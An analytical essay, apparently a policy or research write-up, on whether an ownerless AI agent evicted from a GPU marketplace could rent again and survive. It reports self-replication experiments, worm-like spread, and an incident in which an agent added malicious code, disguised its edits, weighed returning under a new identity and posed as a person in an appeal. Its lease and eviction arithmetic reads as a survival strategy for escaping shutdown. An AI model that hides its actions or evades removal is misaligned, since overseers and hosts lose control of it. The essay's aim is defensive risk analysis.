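Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre GPU, also succeeded in 33%.

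A paying tenant doesn't need to break in, so the more relevant figure is how often a model produced a working copy once it controlled the machine. Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 of those (83%). Nearly all the improvement was in making the copy, which a renter also has to do. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of those (57%).

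At a 57% success rate, an agent would need 1.75 attempts on average. If each attempt took an hour, *R* would rise to 1.75 hours, and an agent with ten-day leases would still run 99.3% of the time. Failed attempts would therefore reduce its running time very little unless it kept making the same mistake.

In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and produced working copies on three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. Each copy took about 54 minutes on average, including the break-in, which supports the estimate of an hour for a replacement.

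The experiments were limited to target machines with simple flaws and no additional defences, which the researchers named in the instructions. Opus and GPT ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. An ownerless agent that depended on such a model could run its copy on an open-weight model instead, but the copy might be less capable than the original.

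Other work suggests that a group of copies can cope with a high failure rate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes agents spreading through an isolated network, where individual attacks often failed but the remaining copies could keep trying. The agents in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* are closer to the marketplace case because they buy their servers. However, tests on a replica market are weak evidence of how real hosting companies would treat a returning customer who had been evicted.

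Renting also limits growth because each new copy adds to the tenant's bill, whereas copies on hacked machines pay no rent. Palisade Research, the organization behind Air and colleagues' experiments, built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. At the example tenant's rates, 13,000 copies with two GPUs each would cost $52,000 an hour, and the tenant's $5,000 deposit would last less than six minutes.

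### Whether an agent would try to return

An agent that can rent again may not try to. As of its December 2025 report, AISI had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate, but the researchers had given them access to a suitable cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. The findings are compatible because the study was designed to prompt replication. An ownerless agent might also rent again without a spontaneous motive, if its creator had told it to stay running.

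An incident in AISI's own testing gives more direct evidence about behaviour after a removal. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested models' hacking skills with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Ten of 122 runs across seven models showed problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. After someone questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

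GitHub suspended the accounts involved, and an agent then appealed while pretending to be a person, according to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*. Marketplace staff should therefore expect appeals from removed agents. Unlike a free GitHub account, however, every new GPU lease costs money. The agents were pursuing a task that AISI had set, and AISI attributes the deception to their efforts to complete it, so the incident doesn't show that an agent would fight to keep a GPU lease for its own sake.

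### METR and RAND on rogue AI

Air and colleagues credit METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This separates whether people could shut down a population of agents from how much damage any one agent could do. On a GPU marketplace, an agent acquires resources by finding another lease, and it may evade shutdown just by finding one before its last copy stops.

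*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same term for agents that outlive the task they were deployed for, and argues that no party could enforce a shutdown across an open environment. The argument fits Akash better than Vast.ai, though even Vast.ai can't shut a tenant down on another marketplace. The paper also expects the agents' actions to remain attributable to the organization that first deployed them, but if an agent has no owner, nobody would be left to answer for its actions.

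Marketplaces can't assume that a new model is unable to copy itself, because developers may no longer screen for this ability before release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and under OpenAI's framework it no longer holds up a release.

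RAND's work mostly concerns much larger emergencies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They also find no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An agent spending $16 an hour would probably fall below any sensible threshold, which leaves the decision to its hosts.

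In another RAND paper from 2025, Vermeer assesses three options the United States could use alone, at short notice and with global reach, against a catastrophic rogue AI. It could build another AI to hunt the rogue one, shut down parts of the internet, or destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Vermeer finds serious limitations and risks in each. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, so it isn't evidence against eviction. If anything, the severity of these options is a good reason to develop local measures before such options are needed.

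RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run four times with different participants, who acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it shaped the international response. A GPU host has an easier task because it can stop a container that is attacking other computers without knowing who or what controls it.

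### Reasons the agent might not last

Scarce GPUs could make replacement much slower than the model assumes. If the agent had to wait a day for two suitable GPUs, it would run 90.9% of the time with ten-day leases but only half the time with one-day leases. But scarcity will hinder an evicted agent less as capable models become smaller. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen3.6 models they tested could also fit on high-end consumer cards, which would give the agent many more hosts to rent from.

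Identity checks could stop the agent from renting on another marketplace, particularly if its creator had opened the verified account it lost. Passing such checks is one of the skills AISI tests, so the checks may not remain reliable.

The need for income limits most agents more, as shown by the agent that earned back 2% of its costs. Eviction adds to the problem because the rent paid while a new copy downloads is wasted. An hour of set-up on two GPUs costs $4, which adds only 0.4% to the rent of a ten-day lease but 10% to that of a ten-hour one. An agent with customers might lose much more, because few people would keep paying for a service that is offline half the time.

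Repeated removals could also attract attention. Suppose that hosts get better at recognizing the agent, so that each lease lasts only half as long as the one before. If the first lasts 240 hours, the total for that copy can never exceed

240 + 120 + 60 + … = 480 hours,

or 20 days, however much money the agent has. If each lease is only 10% shorter than the last, the limit rises to 2,400 hours, or 100 days.

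But moving after an eviction could equally help the agent find hosts that don't inspect their tenants. Suppose that half of all hosts evict it after ten hours and the other half never inspect. If the agent picks hosts at random, each copy will be evicted once on average before it reaches a host that never inspects, where it can stay until the money runs out.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether hosts learn about abusive tenants from each other. An Akash host that closes a lease for abuse currently has no reason code to record that, and a competing host's software may bid on the agent's new order within two minutes.
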